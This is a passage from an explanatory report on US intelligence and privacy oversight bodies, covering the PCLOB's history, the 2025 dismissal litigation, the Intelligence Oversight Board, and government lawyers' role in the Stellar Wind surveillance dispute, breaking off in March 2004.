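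The arrangement broke down over the board's first annual report to Congress. The White House made more than 200 changes to the draft without first telling the members, including deleting a passage on anti-terrorism programmes that intelligence officials considered "potentially problematic" for civil liberties. Board member Lanny Davis resigned in protest in 2007. He told a House subcommittee that July that independent oversight "simply was not possible" while the White House treated the members as part of its staff.

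The following month, Congress made the board an independent agency within the executive branch. Under the 2007 law, all five members need the Senate's consent and serve staggered six-year terms. The president must choose them for their expertise, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Congress also dropped the provisions that placed the board under the president's supervision and had members serve at his pleasure, but it did not list permitted grounds for removal, as it had for the FTC in 1914. The lawsuit over the 2025 dismissals depends largely on how the courts interpret the lack of such a list.

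### What the board can see and do

The board's most important power is that it can read agencies' relevant records, including classified ones, and interview their staff. If an agency unreasonably refuses a request, the board reports the refusal to the agency's head, as an inspector general would. But it can review only what the government does to protect the country from terrorism, and a 2015 amendment denies it access to information about covert action. The board could clearly review a surveillance system that a president had turned on political opponents if officials had justified the system as a counterterrorism measure, but its authority would be open to dispute if they had given another justification.

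To get documents from an outsider, such as a telephone company, a majority of the board's members must ask the attorney general to issue a subpoena. The attorney general can refuse, but must explain why in writing. In 2007, Congress considered giving the board its own subpoena power and decided against it.

The board must report to Congress and the president at least twice a year on its findings, any minority views among its members, and the recommendations that the executive branch did not adopt. It must publish as much of its work as secrecy rules allow, and its members testify when Congress asks. They also advise Congress and the agencies on proposed laws and policies, and coordinate some of the agencies' own privacy officers' work.

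As Walton put it, the board has no authority to make the executive branch, or anyone else, do something or stop doing it. It does not make rules, decide cases or impose penalties.

### The 2014 report on telephone records

The board had its greatest influence after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked classified documents in 2013. The documents showed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records covered the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. The government claimed authority for the collection under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let it obtain business records for terrorism investigations. A bipartisan group of senators asked the board to investigate and report publicly.

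In the board's report of January 23, 2014, a majority concluded that Section 215 did not provide an adequate legal basis for the programme. The majority also found that the programme violated the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, and recommended ending the programme. They disagreed on the legal question with both the executive branch and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which had approved the collection in secret.

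President Obama had announced six days earlier that he would end the programme in its existing form, but he kept it running while officials and Congress worked on a replacement. In June 2015 he signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under Section 215. The NSA stopped the bulk collection that November, 22 months after the board called it unlawful. In a 2016 assessment, the board said the Act had addressed most of the recommendations in its report.

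The board was one of several reasons Congress acted. Snowden had already made the programme public, and a federal appeals court had ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 did not authorise it. But the board gave Congress a legal judgment from presidential appointees who had read the classified records, which outside critics could not provide. It could do so while the programme's supporters still ran the government, and Congress was willing to act on that judgment.

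### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's second inauguration, Trent Morse, a White House personnel official, emailed two of the board's Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. He asked them to resign by the end of January 23 and said they would otherwise lose their positions. Neither resigned. On January 27 the board's staff cut off their email accounts, and Morse wrote to confirm that their positions had ended four days earlier, at 5:01 p.m. When LeBlanc asked for the official order, Morse replied, "This email serves as the Presidential action." He gave no reason for the dismissals.

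Trump had nominated both men in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed them unanimously. He also dismissed the third Democrat but kept Beth Williams, the only Republican. The board had four members at the time, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), and needs three for a quorum.

A new president may reasonably want a board that shares his views on counterterrorism, but Trump could have obtained a Republican majority without dismissing anyone. One seat was empty, and Felten's term ended on January 29, after which he could stay only until the Senate confirmed a successor. Trump could have given Republicans three of the five seats by filling those two. LeBlanc and Felten alleged in their complaint that the "sole purpose" of the dismissals was to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed. The president's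 aides have not offered another explanation in the case, though that does not prove the plaintiffs' allegation.

In October 2024, while it still had a quorum, the board adopted *Policy 102-01* for operating without one. The policy passes the chair's powers to the remaining members and lets even a single remaining member hire staff. The staff may continue working unless the earlier quorum, or the remaining members acting unanimously, restrict them. Williams said at a conference in February 2025 that the staff could continue substantive analysis and publish it "as long as one member remains".

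The board's spokesman told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the board could continue its advice, oversight and current projects. He said it would move ahead "formally" with additional projects once new members arrived. The lack of a quorum may also affect the board's required reports to Congress. It was unable to issue any of its twice-yearly reports between January 2017 and October 2018, during a long gap in membership under the first Trump administration, according to its *Semi-Annual Reports*.

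The 2024 policy usefully kept career staff at work, but it also made their work depend on one person. Williams can restrict what they do, and she has no colleague who could outvote her or publish a dissent. If she left, the condition for publishing staff reports would no longer be met.

The earlier gap shows that a president can weaken the board without dismissing anyone, by leaving seats empty as terms expire. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) reported that disputes between the parties had also delayed appointments under Bush and Obama. For-cause protection would not prevent these vacancies, because it covers only sitting members.

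### *LeBlanc v. PCLOB*

LeBlanc and Felten filed their lawsuit on February 24, 2025. The government argued that it needed no cause to dismiss them because the board's statute does not limit removal, and it did not claim to have cause.

Walton agreed that the text contains no such limit. The plaintiffs had pointed to their six-year terms, but since 1897 courts have treated a fixed term as a maximum rather than a guarantee. Calling an agency "independent" may mean only that it is separate from other agencies. Walton thought Congress's 2007 rewrite of the statute counted against the plaintiffs on this point, because Congress could have added an express protection and did not.

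He nevertheless inferred one from the board's structure and function. In *Severino v. Biden* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, had said that an agency's structure and function can show that Congress meant to limit removal if the agency's work is incompatible with at-will removal. The official in *Severino*, who lost, sat on the council of the Administrative Conference, an advisory body that studies how agencies can improve their procedures. The conference has up to 101 members, roughly half of them from the executive branch.

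Walton found the privacy board very different. It has five expert members from outside the government, with limits on party membership and staggered terms. It works for Congress as well as the president, and its job often requires it to criticise the executive branch, as it did in 2014. He concluded that Congress could not have wanted members to do that work under constant threat of dismissal. Congress also deleted the phrase about the president's pleasure, which supports him, since it is hard to see why Congress would remove it and expect nothing to change. The government replied that Congress had replaced the whole section in 2007, so a court should not read much into the loss of one phrase.

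Walton then held that the Constitution allowed this protection. *Humphrey's Executor*, which the Supreme Court had not yet overruled, permitted it for expert boards without substantial executive power. He concluded that the privacy board qualified because it helps Congress make laws and cannot bind anyone.

On May 21, 2025, Walton declared the dismissals void and ordered the board's officials to treat LeBlanc and Felten as members. Four months later, Judge Reyes refused to reinstate the inspectors general, partly because Trump could have given notice and lawfully removed them after 30 days. Walton interpreted the privacy board's statute as allowing Trump to dismiss members only for cause, so giving notice would not have been enough.

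The order lasted less than six weeks. On July 1 three judges of the D.C. Circuit suspended it during the appeal, in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). They thought the government was likely to win because Congress must use "very clear and explicit language" to restrict the president's removal power. The Supreme Court had repeated that rule four days earlier, in a case about a health advisory panel. The judges acknowledged that the Supreme Court had occasionally inferred a protection that Congress had not written, but only for bodies that judge cases, which the privacy board does not do. In 1958, for example, the Court protected members of a commission that decided claims for war damage.

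The judges also held that forcing a president to work with officials he has removed irreparably harms his control of the executive branch. They said such reinstatements "sever a key constitutional link between the People and their elected President". LeBlanc and Felten warned that the board would lack a quorum, but the Supreme Court had allowed the dismissals at the labour board and the Merit Systems Protection Board despite similar warnings.

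This was a prediction about the appeal, not a final ruling, but the full court declined to reconsider it on July 18. Twenty states and Arizona's legislature then filed a brief supporting the government, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Members of Congress (2025) filed one supporting LeBlanc and Felten, as did the privacy scholar Peter Swire, in *Brief of Peter Swire as Amicus Curiae Supporting Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025). The court had scheduled oral argument for October 28, but on October 1 it took the case off the calendar to wait for *Slaughter* (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

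On November 13, 2026, James (2026), writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, urged judges to side with the dismissed members and warned that the case could affect other agencies, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. Four days later, a D.C. Circuit panel heard arguments about Trump's removal of members of "two obscure government boards", according to Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*. The timing suggests, but does not confirm, that the privacy board was one of the two. The appeal appeared to be undecided in early December.

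Even a complete victory for Felten and LeBlanc would no longer restore the board's quorum. Under Walton's order, Felten could serve until January 29, 2026, at the latest, and that date has passed. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but if he returned, he and Williams would be the only members, and a quorum requires three.

### Reviewing, reporting and executive power

*Slaughter* has made the constitutional part of the case harder for the dismissed members. Walton doubted that the board used any executive power, but under *Humphrey's* he only had to find that it did not use much. *Humphrey's* now applies only to agencies with no executive power, so LeBlanc has to argue that the board has none.

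The board's limited powers and its past work give his argument good support. The board has none of the three powers that decided the FTC's case, or the subpoena and arrest powers that weaken the inspectors general's claim. Its 2014 report closely matches the investigating and reporting that the Court allowed in *Buckley*. Senators asked for the report, the board investigated, and Congress used the findings when it changed the law.

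The government can answer that the board does more than inform Congress. In the district court it listed three functions that it considered executive: advising the president on national security, seeking subpoenas through the attorney general, and coordinating the work of agencies' privacy officers. Walton replied convincingly that the attorney general makes the decision about subpoenas. The other two functions are harder for LeBlanc to answer. A congressional committee can advise Congress from outside the executive branch, but a president has a strong claim to choose his own advisers, and the privacy officers work for agencies that he runs.

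The statute places the board in the executive branch, and the D.C. Circuit described its members as principal officers who report only to the president. If that is right, they cannot rely on the exception for inferior officers that might still help some inspectors general. The distinction in *Slaughter* between agencies that assist Congress and agencies forced on the president does not settle the board's legal position, because the 2007 law gave the board duties to both branches.

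Other rulings since *Slaughter* do little to help LeBlanc. The next day the Supreme Court refused to review a decision upholding the dismissal of a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reported. That board's work resembles a court's and might seem to need more independence than writing reports does. But because its decisions bind agencies, its members' defeat does not settle the position of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has no power to bind anyone.

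The privacy board has a better constitutional argument than the inspectors general, but its greater problem is the statute, which contains no explicit limit on removal. The appeals court can rule for Trump on that ground alone, and judges usually avoid a constitutional question if they can decide a case without it. LeBlanc would then lose, and the ruling would leave open whether Congress could protect the board by adding an explicit limit.

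### The board in late 2026

In November 2026 the board's list of its recent work, PCLOB's *Events and Press*, still named only one member, Williams. The most important item on the list is the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which the board labelled a staff report. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA, the FBI and other agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The collection also picks up messages to and from Americans, and analysts can search the stored data for an American's name or email address.

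In 2023, when the board had a quorum, a majority recommended that Congress require a court to review every such search for an American. Williams and another member, Richard DiZinno, dissented from that recommendation. In their report of April 2, 2026, the staff took a much more favourable view of the programme, concluding that Section 702 remained highly valuable and that recent reforms had improved compliance. They also warned that the FBI might miss threats if its agents became too reluctant to search for Americans' information.

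Critics blamed the change on the dismissals. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, who called the board's report "a BethCLOB report". Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, noted that Williams had served in Trump's first administration and said no one should "fall for" the report. A spokesman for the board answered that professional staff had written it under rules the full board adopted in 2024.

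The facts had also changed since 2023. FBI searches for Americans' information fell from more than 57,000 that year to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Congress had also tightened the rules in 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) praised the staff for a detailed account of how the programme now works. The blog pointed to new penalties for FBI agents who misuse searches. It also pointed to a continuing dispute, which the staff had noted, over the Justice Department's limits on Congress's access to surveillance court proceedings. A full board might have softened its view too, but it would have had to argue the point with members who had wanted court review, and Congress could have read both sides.

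LeBlanc and Felten told the court in 2025 that the board was very unlikely to finish a report on Section 702 before the law was due to expire in April 2026. The board's staff published a staff report 18 days before that date, so the board could still deliver timely information with one member. But Williams also published an opinion article urging Congress to renew Section 702, which made it harder to present the staff's conclusions as independent of her position.

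The board's other work has been less contentious. In December 2025 it held a public forum on "debanking", the closing of customers' bank accounts, and on how the government's financial tools against terrorism affect privacy. Williams met the European Union's justice commissioner in July 2026 to discuss the board's role in an agreement on transatlantic transfers of personal data. LeBlanc had warned after his dismissal that removing the Democrats would harm relations with Europe on privacy, according to Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025).

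By late November 2026 the staff had also published a report on how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats. They credited the FBI with considerable effort, but found that the process lacked rigour and clarity and had little effect on where the bureau put its resources. The staff can evidently still criticise a powerful agency, but a president may welcome criticism of how well the FBI manages its work. None of the reports that the board listed in November 2026 announced anything like its 2014 finding that a surveillance programme run by the president's own administration was illegal.

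## The Intelligence Oversight Board

A president created the Intelligence Oversight Board (IOB), a small panel, by executive order, and any president could abolish it with another order. Presidents choose its members and can dismiss them at will. Dismissed members would have no grounds to sue, unlike those of the privacy board, whose posts Congress had created by statute. *Trump v. Slaughter* did not change the IOB's position, because no law had ever protected it.

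### Ford's order and the reporting chain

President Gerald Ford announced the board on February 17, 1976, with Robert Murphy, a retired diplomat, as chair, according to *The Intelligence Community*, a State Department collection of official records. Congress had spent the previous year investigating domestic spying and assassination plots by the intelligence agencies. Savage (2008) writes in *President weakens espionage oversight* that Ford wanted to head off laws that would have given Congress more oversight of intelligence.

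Ford's *Executive Order 11905* (1976) made the agencies' watchdogs the board's main source of information. Inspectors general and general counsels, the agencies' chief lawyers, had to report any activity that raised "questions of legality or propriety". The board's three members, who came from outside the government, reviewed these reports and sent their findings to the president and the attorney general at least every quarter. They had to tell both promptly about any activity that raised serious questions about legality, and told only the president about activities that seemed lawful but improper.

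Inspectors general and general counsels also had to tell the board whenever the head of their agency ordered them not to report something. The rule was clever because an agency head who tried to hide an abuse this way would give them something else to report. It assumed that the agency head was the likely wrongdoer and that the president would correct the abuse. The orders that Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama later issued do not repeat the rule.

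Agency watchdogs were still reporting to the board three decades later. In August 2007, the CIA's inspector general wrote to the board's general counsel with the results of a completed investigation (Helgerson, 2007). The CIA released the letter in 2010 with the subject blacked out.

### How later presidents rewrote the order

In 1993 President Bill Clinton made the board a committee of a larger body, now called the President's Intelligence Advisory Board. The advisory board has up to 16 members and assesses how well the intelligence agencies perform. Under Clinton's Executive Order 12863, members of both boards served without pay, and the president could dismiss them at will. They had to promise never to reveal classified information they learned there, except to the president or people the president designated.

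Because of that promise, the board could not report to Congress itself. The National Security Act requires the president to make sure that the congressional intelligence committees learn promptly of any illegal intelligence activity, so if the board found any, the president would decide whether to comply.

Bush replaced Clinton's order with *Executive Order 13462* (2008), and Obama amended it with *Executive Order 13516* (2009).

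| | Ford, 1976 | Clinton, 1993 | Bush, 2008 | Obama, 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Three, from outside government | Up to four, from the advisory board | Up to five, whom the president picks from the advisory board | As in 2008 |
| Regular reports to the board | Inspectors general and general counsels, at least quarterly | Inspectors general and general counsels, at least quarterly | Director of National Intelligence, at least twice a year | As in 2008 |
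| What the board tells the president | Findings each quarter; serious questions of legality or propriety promptly | Activities that may break a law, executive order or presidential directive | The same activities, if officials are not dealing with them adequately; anything he should hear immediately | As in 2008 |
| What the board tells the attorney general | Findings each quarter; serious questions of legality promptly | Activities that may break a law, executive order or presidential directive | No stated duty; the Director of National Intelligence refers possible crimes | Possible federal crimes and other matters within the attorney general's authority |
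| Who decides what information the board needs | The board | The board | Not stated | The board |

Under Bush's order, the Director of National Intelligence receives copies of the agencies' violation reports, checks whether departments have corrected the problems, and sends the board an analysis. The order also ended the requirement that inspectors general report to the board every three months. Instead, the head of each department decides which of its offices will report. Five months earlier, KPBS's *White House May Alter Intel Oversight Procedure* (2007) had described the plan as having the board delegate most of its responsibilities.

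A White House spokesman, Tony Fratto, denied that the order weakened the board. He said it updated the rules after Congress created the director's post in 2004, and that the board could still contact the attorney general because every official has a general duty to report crimes. The first point is reasonable, since someone who runs the intelligence community should know when its members break the rules. But according to Savage, critics counter that the director may have approved the activity in question.

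Savage also wrote that the board would now tell the president of a problem only if other officials were not already dealing with it adequately. The text is a little broader, because it separately requires the board to inform the president of anything that "should be immediately reported", a clause that a determined board could use often.

Obama restored the board's duty to refer possible crimes and its right to decide what information it needs. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2009) pointed out that he did not bring back the quarterly reports from the agencies. He also kept Bush's test of whether other officials were dealing with a problem adequately. FAS called strengthening the board in this way one of the easiest reforms for a president to make, since it gave Congress and the public no new information and did not limit the president's authority.

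### The Contra opinion of 1985

No inspector general covers the White House, but the Intelligence Oversight Board sits inside it and had a chance in 1985 to notice misconduct by the president's own staff.

The year before, Congress had passed a version of the Boland Amendment that cut off American support for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The ban covered the CIA, the Defense Department and any other "agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities". Oliver North, a Marine officer on the staff of the National Security Council, helped the rebels get money and weapons anyway. The council is the president's committee on foreign and military policy, and its staff work for the White House.

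After newspapers reported on North's activities in the summer of 1985, the board's counsel, Bretton Sciaroni, looked into whether they were legal. In September he advised that the amendment did not apply to the council's staff, because the council was not an intelligence agency.

This reading was defensible because the statute did not name the council. When Congress investigated the affair in 1987, the minority on its committees also argued in its report that the amendment did not cover the council's staff. The majority disagreed, because the council directs the country's intelligence work and so is plainly "involved" in it. The majority's reading is more natural, since Congress added the phrase to cover bodies it had not listed.

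Sciaroni's investigation of the facts is harder to defend. He told the committees that he had talked to North for only a few minutes and that North had denied giving the rebels military help. He had not seen the documents that would have contradicted North. The board had the authority to investigate, but Sciaroni, its counsel, had only recently qualified as a lawyer and largely took North's word. White House officials could then cite his opinion in their defence.

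### Violation reports after 2001

After the attacks of September 2001, the FBI began many more national security investigations, and its agents sometimes broke the rules. *In Intelligence World, a Mute Watchdog* (Solomon, 2007) reports that the FBI told the board of a few hundred violations. The Justice Department told Congress that the board sent the attorney general no reports of legal violations during the first five and a half years of the Bush administration's counterterrorism effort. The board had no members for the first two years of Bush's presidency.

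The blog emptywheel quotes a letter of April 21, 2005, in which the FBI disclosed to the board that it had carried out an investigation contrary to the attorney general's guidelines "and/or laws, executive orders and presidential directives". This wording does not distinguish a breach of an internal guideline from a breach of the law. It was the board's job to sort the reports, but it did not identify which of them described illegal conduct. In spring 2007 it finally forwarded reports of violations from 2006.

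The FBI sent copies of its reports directly to the attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, so he was informed despite the board's silence. But he lacked a judgment from people outside the Justice Department, which Clinton's order, then still in force, required the board to provide. In February 2006, while the country was arguing over whether the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance was legal, Bush had named three members to the board, as FAS's *White House Names Three to Intel Oversight Board* (2006) reported. One of them, Donald Evans, had been his Commerce Secretary.

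Other presidents left gaps too. The Oversight Board draws its members from the advisory board, so it has no members when the advisory board is empty. *President's Intel Advisory Board Members All Resigned* (Aftergood, 2009) reports that the whole advisory board resigned by mutual agreement when Bush left office. In March 2009 a White House official suggested that new members might be named within weeks, but Obama did not announce any until October 28. Trump, in his first term, and Biden each took more than 15 months to name a chair.

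In May 2013, a month before newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents, Obama's White House reduced the advisory board from 14 members to four. Unlike the privacy board, the Oversight Board never publicly gave a view on the telephone records programme.

### The members in 2025 and 2026

In December 2024 Trump chose Devin Nunes to chair the advisory board, as Fortune's *Trump taps Truth Social CEO to lead intelligence advisory board* (2024) reported. Nunes knew the agencies well from having chaired the House Intelligence Committee, but he also ran Trump's social media company and so depended on the president for his job.

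The White House's *President Trump Announces the President's Intelligence Advisory Board* (2025) named Nunes and 11 others that February. Three had obvious government experience. Reince Priebus had been Trump's chief of staff, Robert O'Brien his national security adviser, and Brad Wenstrup a Republican congressman. The rest were Wayne Berman, Amaryllis Fox Kennedy, Sander Gerber, Scott Glabe, Thomas Hicks, Jeremy Katz, Joshua Lobel and Katie Miller. According to the announcement, they would help ensure that the intelligence agencies were working "to advance the President's America First agenda".

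Clinton's order listed "independence" among the qualifications required of members. Bush dropped that word in 2008 and asked only that members not work for the federal government, and Obama narrowed the exclusion to full-time employees. The members Trump chose therefore did not have to be independent of him.

The announcement did not say which of the 12, if any, would sit on the Oversight Board. The White House does not appear to have named any members since, and no action by the board in 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. That is weak evidence of inactivity, because the board has always done most of its work in secret. But without public information, an intelligence officer could not easily find out whether anyone was reading violation reports.

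The other recipient of those reports, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, also took charge of AI policy at the White House in October 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. If an intelligence agency misused an AI system, Clayton would analyse the violation for the board while also being responsible for the president's AI policy.

### Advising a president in confidence

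Agencies have good reasons to be more open with a board like this than with a public critic. The board cannot publish their secrets or cut their budgets, and a president who hears of a problem privately can correct it without admitting a scandal. The board's mandate also covers all intelligence activities, including covert action, about which the privacy board has no right to information. The board gives a president who wants the agencies to obey the law an outside check on what their directors tell him.

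The best public example is the board's report on Guatemala, which the Clinton administration published in 1996. The board criticised the CIA for not telling Congress enough about its payments to informants it knew to be torturers and killers. Clinton had ordered the review the year before, after a congressman revealed the CIA's links to a Guatemalan officer. The board was willing to criticise a powerful agency, and the president wanted its findings and allowed them to be published. FAS's *White House Intel Advisory Board Has No Members* similarly observes that the advisory board's performance seemed to depend on how qualified its members were and how receptive the administration was.

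The board may have had other successes that remain unknown, since a private warning that stopped an illegal operation would leave no public trace. The failures of 1985 and 2001 to 2007 came out because Congress and reporters investigated. The public record therefore probably makes the board look worse at policing agencies than it is.

The Intelligence Oversight Board is weak against a president, and secrecy cannot explain that away. If officials at the National Security Agency discovered that the agency was reading the messages of the president's political opponents, they could report it to the board, with a copy to the Director of National Intelligence. The board could then inform the president and refer a possible crime to the attorney general. This might end the surveillance within days if the agency's director had begun it on his own. But if the president had ordered it, the board would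 be telling him what he already knew, and the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence would be his appointees, whom he could dismiss.

A president can also change the rules the board applies. Its jobs include reporting activities that violate an executive order, but Savage writes that the Bush administration believed the president could secretly authorise spies to ignore such an order without revoking it. The board would then have no violation to report, unless the activity also broke a statute. A president could also give the work to White House staff, as in the Contra affair, and argue that it was not an intelligence activity.

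Members of the Intelligence Oversight Board who objected could resign and tell Congress why, as Lanny Davis of the privacy board did in 2007. But they would have to leave out anything classified, which would probably include the abuse itself.

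## Government lawyers, from the 2004 surveillance dispute to the dismissals since 2025

In March 2004 several of the Justice Department's most senior lawyers prepared to resign over a secret surveillance programme that President George W. Bush had ordered. Within a week he agreed to change the programme. This is the best-documented case of officials inside a secret programme making a president back down.

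### Why officials want a lawyer's approval

Every department and large intelligence agency has a general counsel, who tells its head what the law allows. The president appoints most departments' general counsels and can dismiss them at will. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have a Judge Advocate General as well, an officer who leads the service's uniformed lawyers. Those lawyers advise commanders on matters such as which targets the laws of war permit them to attack.

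The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) in the Justice Department makes the final decision on most legal questions inside the executive branch. It drafts opinions for the attorney general and the president's counsel, answers agencies' questions and reviews every executive order before the president signs it. Because agencies treat its opinions as binding, an agency head can use one to overrule a general counsel who has doubts.

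An OLC opinion also protects the people who rely on it. The Justice Department brings federal prosecutions, and it would struggle to convict someone for doing what its own lawyers had called lawful. In April 2009, for example, Attorney General Eric Holder promised not to prosecute CIA officers who had relied in good faith on the office's opinions about harsh interrogation, even though the Obama administration had withdrawn those opinions.

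An official who fears prison may therefore refuse to act until OLC approves, which gives its lawyers influence that auditors lack. But that protection also gives a president a strong reason to find a lawyer who will approve. The president appoints the head of OLC and can dismiss them for any reason.

### One lawyer for a secret programme

Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the White House asked Michael Hayden, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), whether the agency could do more against terrorism. Hayden said it could not under its existing authority, and then listed what would be useful and technically possible with broader authority. His list became the basis of a programme that Bush secretly authorised on October 4, 2001. The NSA code-named it Stellar Wind.

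Congress later ordered an investigation by the inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They interviewed about 200 people before publishing their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). Several central figures, including Vice President Dick Cheney's counsel, David Addington, declined to talk to them or did not reply.

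Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the government generally needs an order from a special court before it wiretaps anyone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. Intentionally conducting such surveillance without legal authority is a crime. Under Bush's order, the NSA intercepted without the court's approval international calls and emails if it thought one party had links to al-Qaeda. It also collected phone and internet metadata, the records of who contacted whom. The Inspectors General of the DOJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009) described the metadata collection in a classified version of their report, which the government released with many deletions in 2015.

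Bush renewed the order about every 45 days, and each time the attorney general, John Ashcroft, certified its "form and legality", although no law required him to. Alberto Gonzales, then Bush's White House counsel, told investigators that the signature reassured the NSA, which was doing something new, and the private companies helping it. He added that, for "purely political considerations", the signature would also be useful if Congress or an inspector general ever looked into the programme.

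Hayden explained the order to 80 or 90 NSA employees at the start. Bush personally decided who else could be *read in*, meaning formally given access to the programme. In the Justice Department, outside the FBI, only three officials knew of it before May 2003: Ashcroft, John Yoo (a deputy in OLC) and the department's head of intelligence policy. Yoo's superior, Jay Bybee, was not among them and later learned from the press that Yoo had been writing opinions on the subject. Ashcroft asked the White House to read in his deputy and his chief of staff, but it did not approve the request.

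Ashcroft signed the first certification on the day he learned of the programme. Yoo did not write an opinion on it until November 2, four weeks later. He acknowledged that FISA purports to be the only legal route to this kind of surveillance, but argued that reading it that way would violate the Constitution, because Congress cannot restrict a president's power to conduct warrantless searches that protect national security. In his view, the only remaining question was whether the searches were reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, and he thought they were, because no government interest is more compelling than the nation's security.

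Yoo's successors found serious gaps in this reasoning. Yoo did not mention that FISA allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress had considered wartime and chosen a limit. He also ignored *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court blocked President Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. It is the leading authority on what a president may do when Congress has passed a law to the contrary. Yoo's opinions also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, so they could not show that those activities were legal.

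OLC normally has several lawyers check each opinion, and any of them could have spotted the missing provision. The Justice Department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on one lawyer. By limiting access, the White House had prevented the department from doing its job.

### What the NSA's lawyers and inspector general could see

Hayden also asked the NSA's general counsel, Robert Deitz, whether the order was lawful. According to the NSA inspector general's account, quoted in emptywheel's *The Magic Lawyering Behind Stellar Wind*, Deitz answered on October 5, a day after Bush signed the order. He said he believed it was lawful and that the Supreme Court would probably agree, though not unanimously. When Deitz asked to read Yoo's opinion, Addington refused and read him a few paragraphs over a secure phone line, according to emptywheel's *Working Thread NSA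 IG Report* (2013), so Deitz could not test the reasoning his agency was relying on.

Joel Brenner, who became the NSA's inspector general in April 2002, learned of the programme later still. Hayden briefed him four months after he took the job, when the surveillance had been running for ten months. In *Reflections on the IG's Role, Stellarwind, and the Information Sharing Fiasco*, Brenner recalls that Hayden let him read the president's orders but told him not to copy them. He copied them anyway and locked the copies in a safe, because he would not oversee a huge programme without a record of its terms.

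Brenner thought an ordinary audit would come too late, because he could not audit data the NSA had never kept, so he began reviewing the programme while it was running. His team asked for written rules, time limits on keeping data and a record of who had approved each interception. When the programme's managers stalled, he went to their offices and warned them that the secret would come out one day. When it did, they could either prove they had followed the president's orders or face Congress on television looking like "public enemies". He says they cooperated from then on.

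Brenner believed that Stellar Wind violated FISA on its face, but that Bush had the power to run it briefly in an emergency if he then asked Congress to change the law. He told his colleagues that avoiding FISA was a blunder. Still, he saw his own duty as overseeing the programme, and his office measured it against the president's orders. The NSA Office of the Inspector General lists twelve reports on the programme and related activities between 2003 and 2008. The office found no evidence of intentional misuse by the NSA's staff, but that finding does not address whether the president's orders were legal.

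In December 2003 Brenner and the NSA's deputy general counsel asked the Justice Department for Yoo's opinions. Addington turned up unexpectedly at the meeting and refused, saying that Hayden himself had to make any such request. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that the programme was two years old by then and that neither the NSA's inspector general nor its two most senior lawyers had seen the full text of the original opinion.

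A few outsiders also knew about the programme. The White House and Hayden briefed the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees from October 2001, and Hayden says that nobody at the briefings ever suggested stopping it. On the surveillance court, only the presiding judge had access. The Intelligence Oversight Board had no members when the programme began.

### Goldsmith's review

The first serious challenge resulted from ordinary staff turnover. Yoo left the Justice Department in May 2003, and the White House chose Patrick Philbin, another department lawyer, to replace him as adviser on the programme. Philbin noticed the missing wartime provision. In August he told Ashcroft that Yoo's analysis had problems but its conclusions were probably right, and advised him to keep signing.

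Jack Goldsmith became head of OLC that October. Philbin pressed Addington to let Goldsmith see the programme, and Addington agreed in November after making Philbin justify the request. If Addington had kept Goldsmith out, as the White House had kept out Bybee, Philbin would have faced the White House without the head of the office whose opinions were in question.

Goldsmith and Philbin tried to find a better legal basis. A week after the September 11 attacks, Congress had authorised the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. Armies have long intercepted enemy communications, so Goldsmith reasoned that Congress had in effect exempted such interception from FISA. That argument could support listening to al-Qaeda's calls, but not everything else the NSA was doing. Most of the details are still hidden in the official report, but The Week's *How the NSA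 won its war* identifies the bulk collection of internet data as the activity to which the department objected in March 2004. It is harder to argue that an authorisation to fight al-Qaeda covers records about people with no connection to it.

Goldsmith thought Yoo's opinions were flawed but had not yet concluded that the programme was illegal, so he advised Ashcroft to certify it again in December and January. In December he also asked the White House to give James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, access to the programme, because he expected to need help making his case. Gonzales and Addington "bristle[d]", according to Goldsmith's notes, but agreed in late January. Comey agreed that the concerns were sound. He was particularly troubled that Yoo's theory meant ignoring an act of Congress without fully informing Congress.

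### Comey's refusal and the threat to resign

On March 4, 2004, Ashcroft told Comey over lunch that he shared these concerns. A few hours later Ashcroft was in hospital with severe pancreatitis, and Comey became acting attorney general. Bush's current order was due to expire on March 11.

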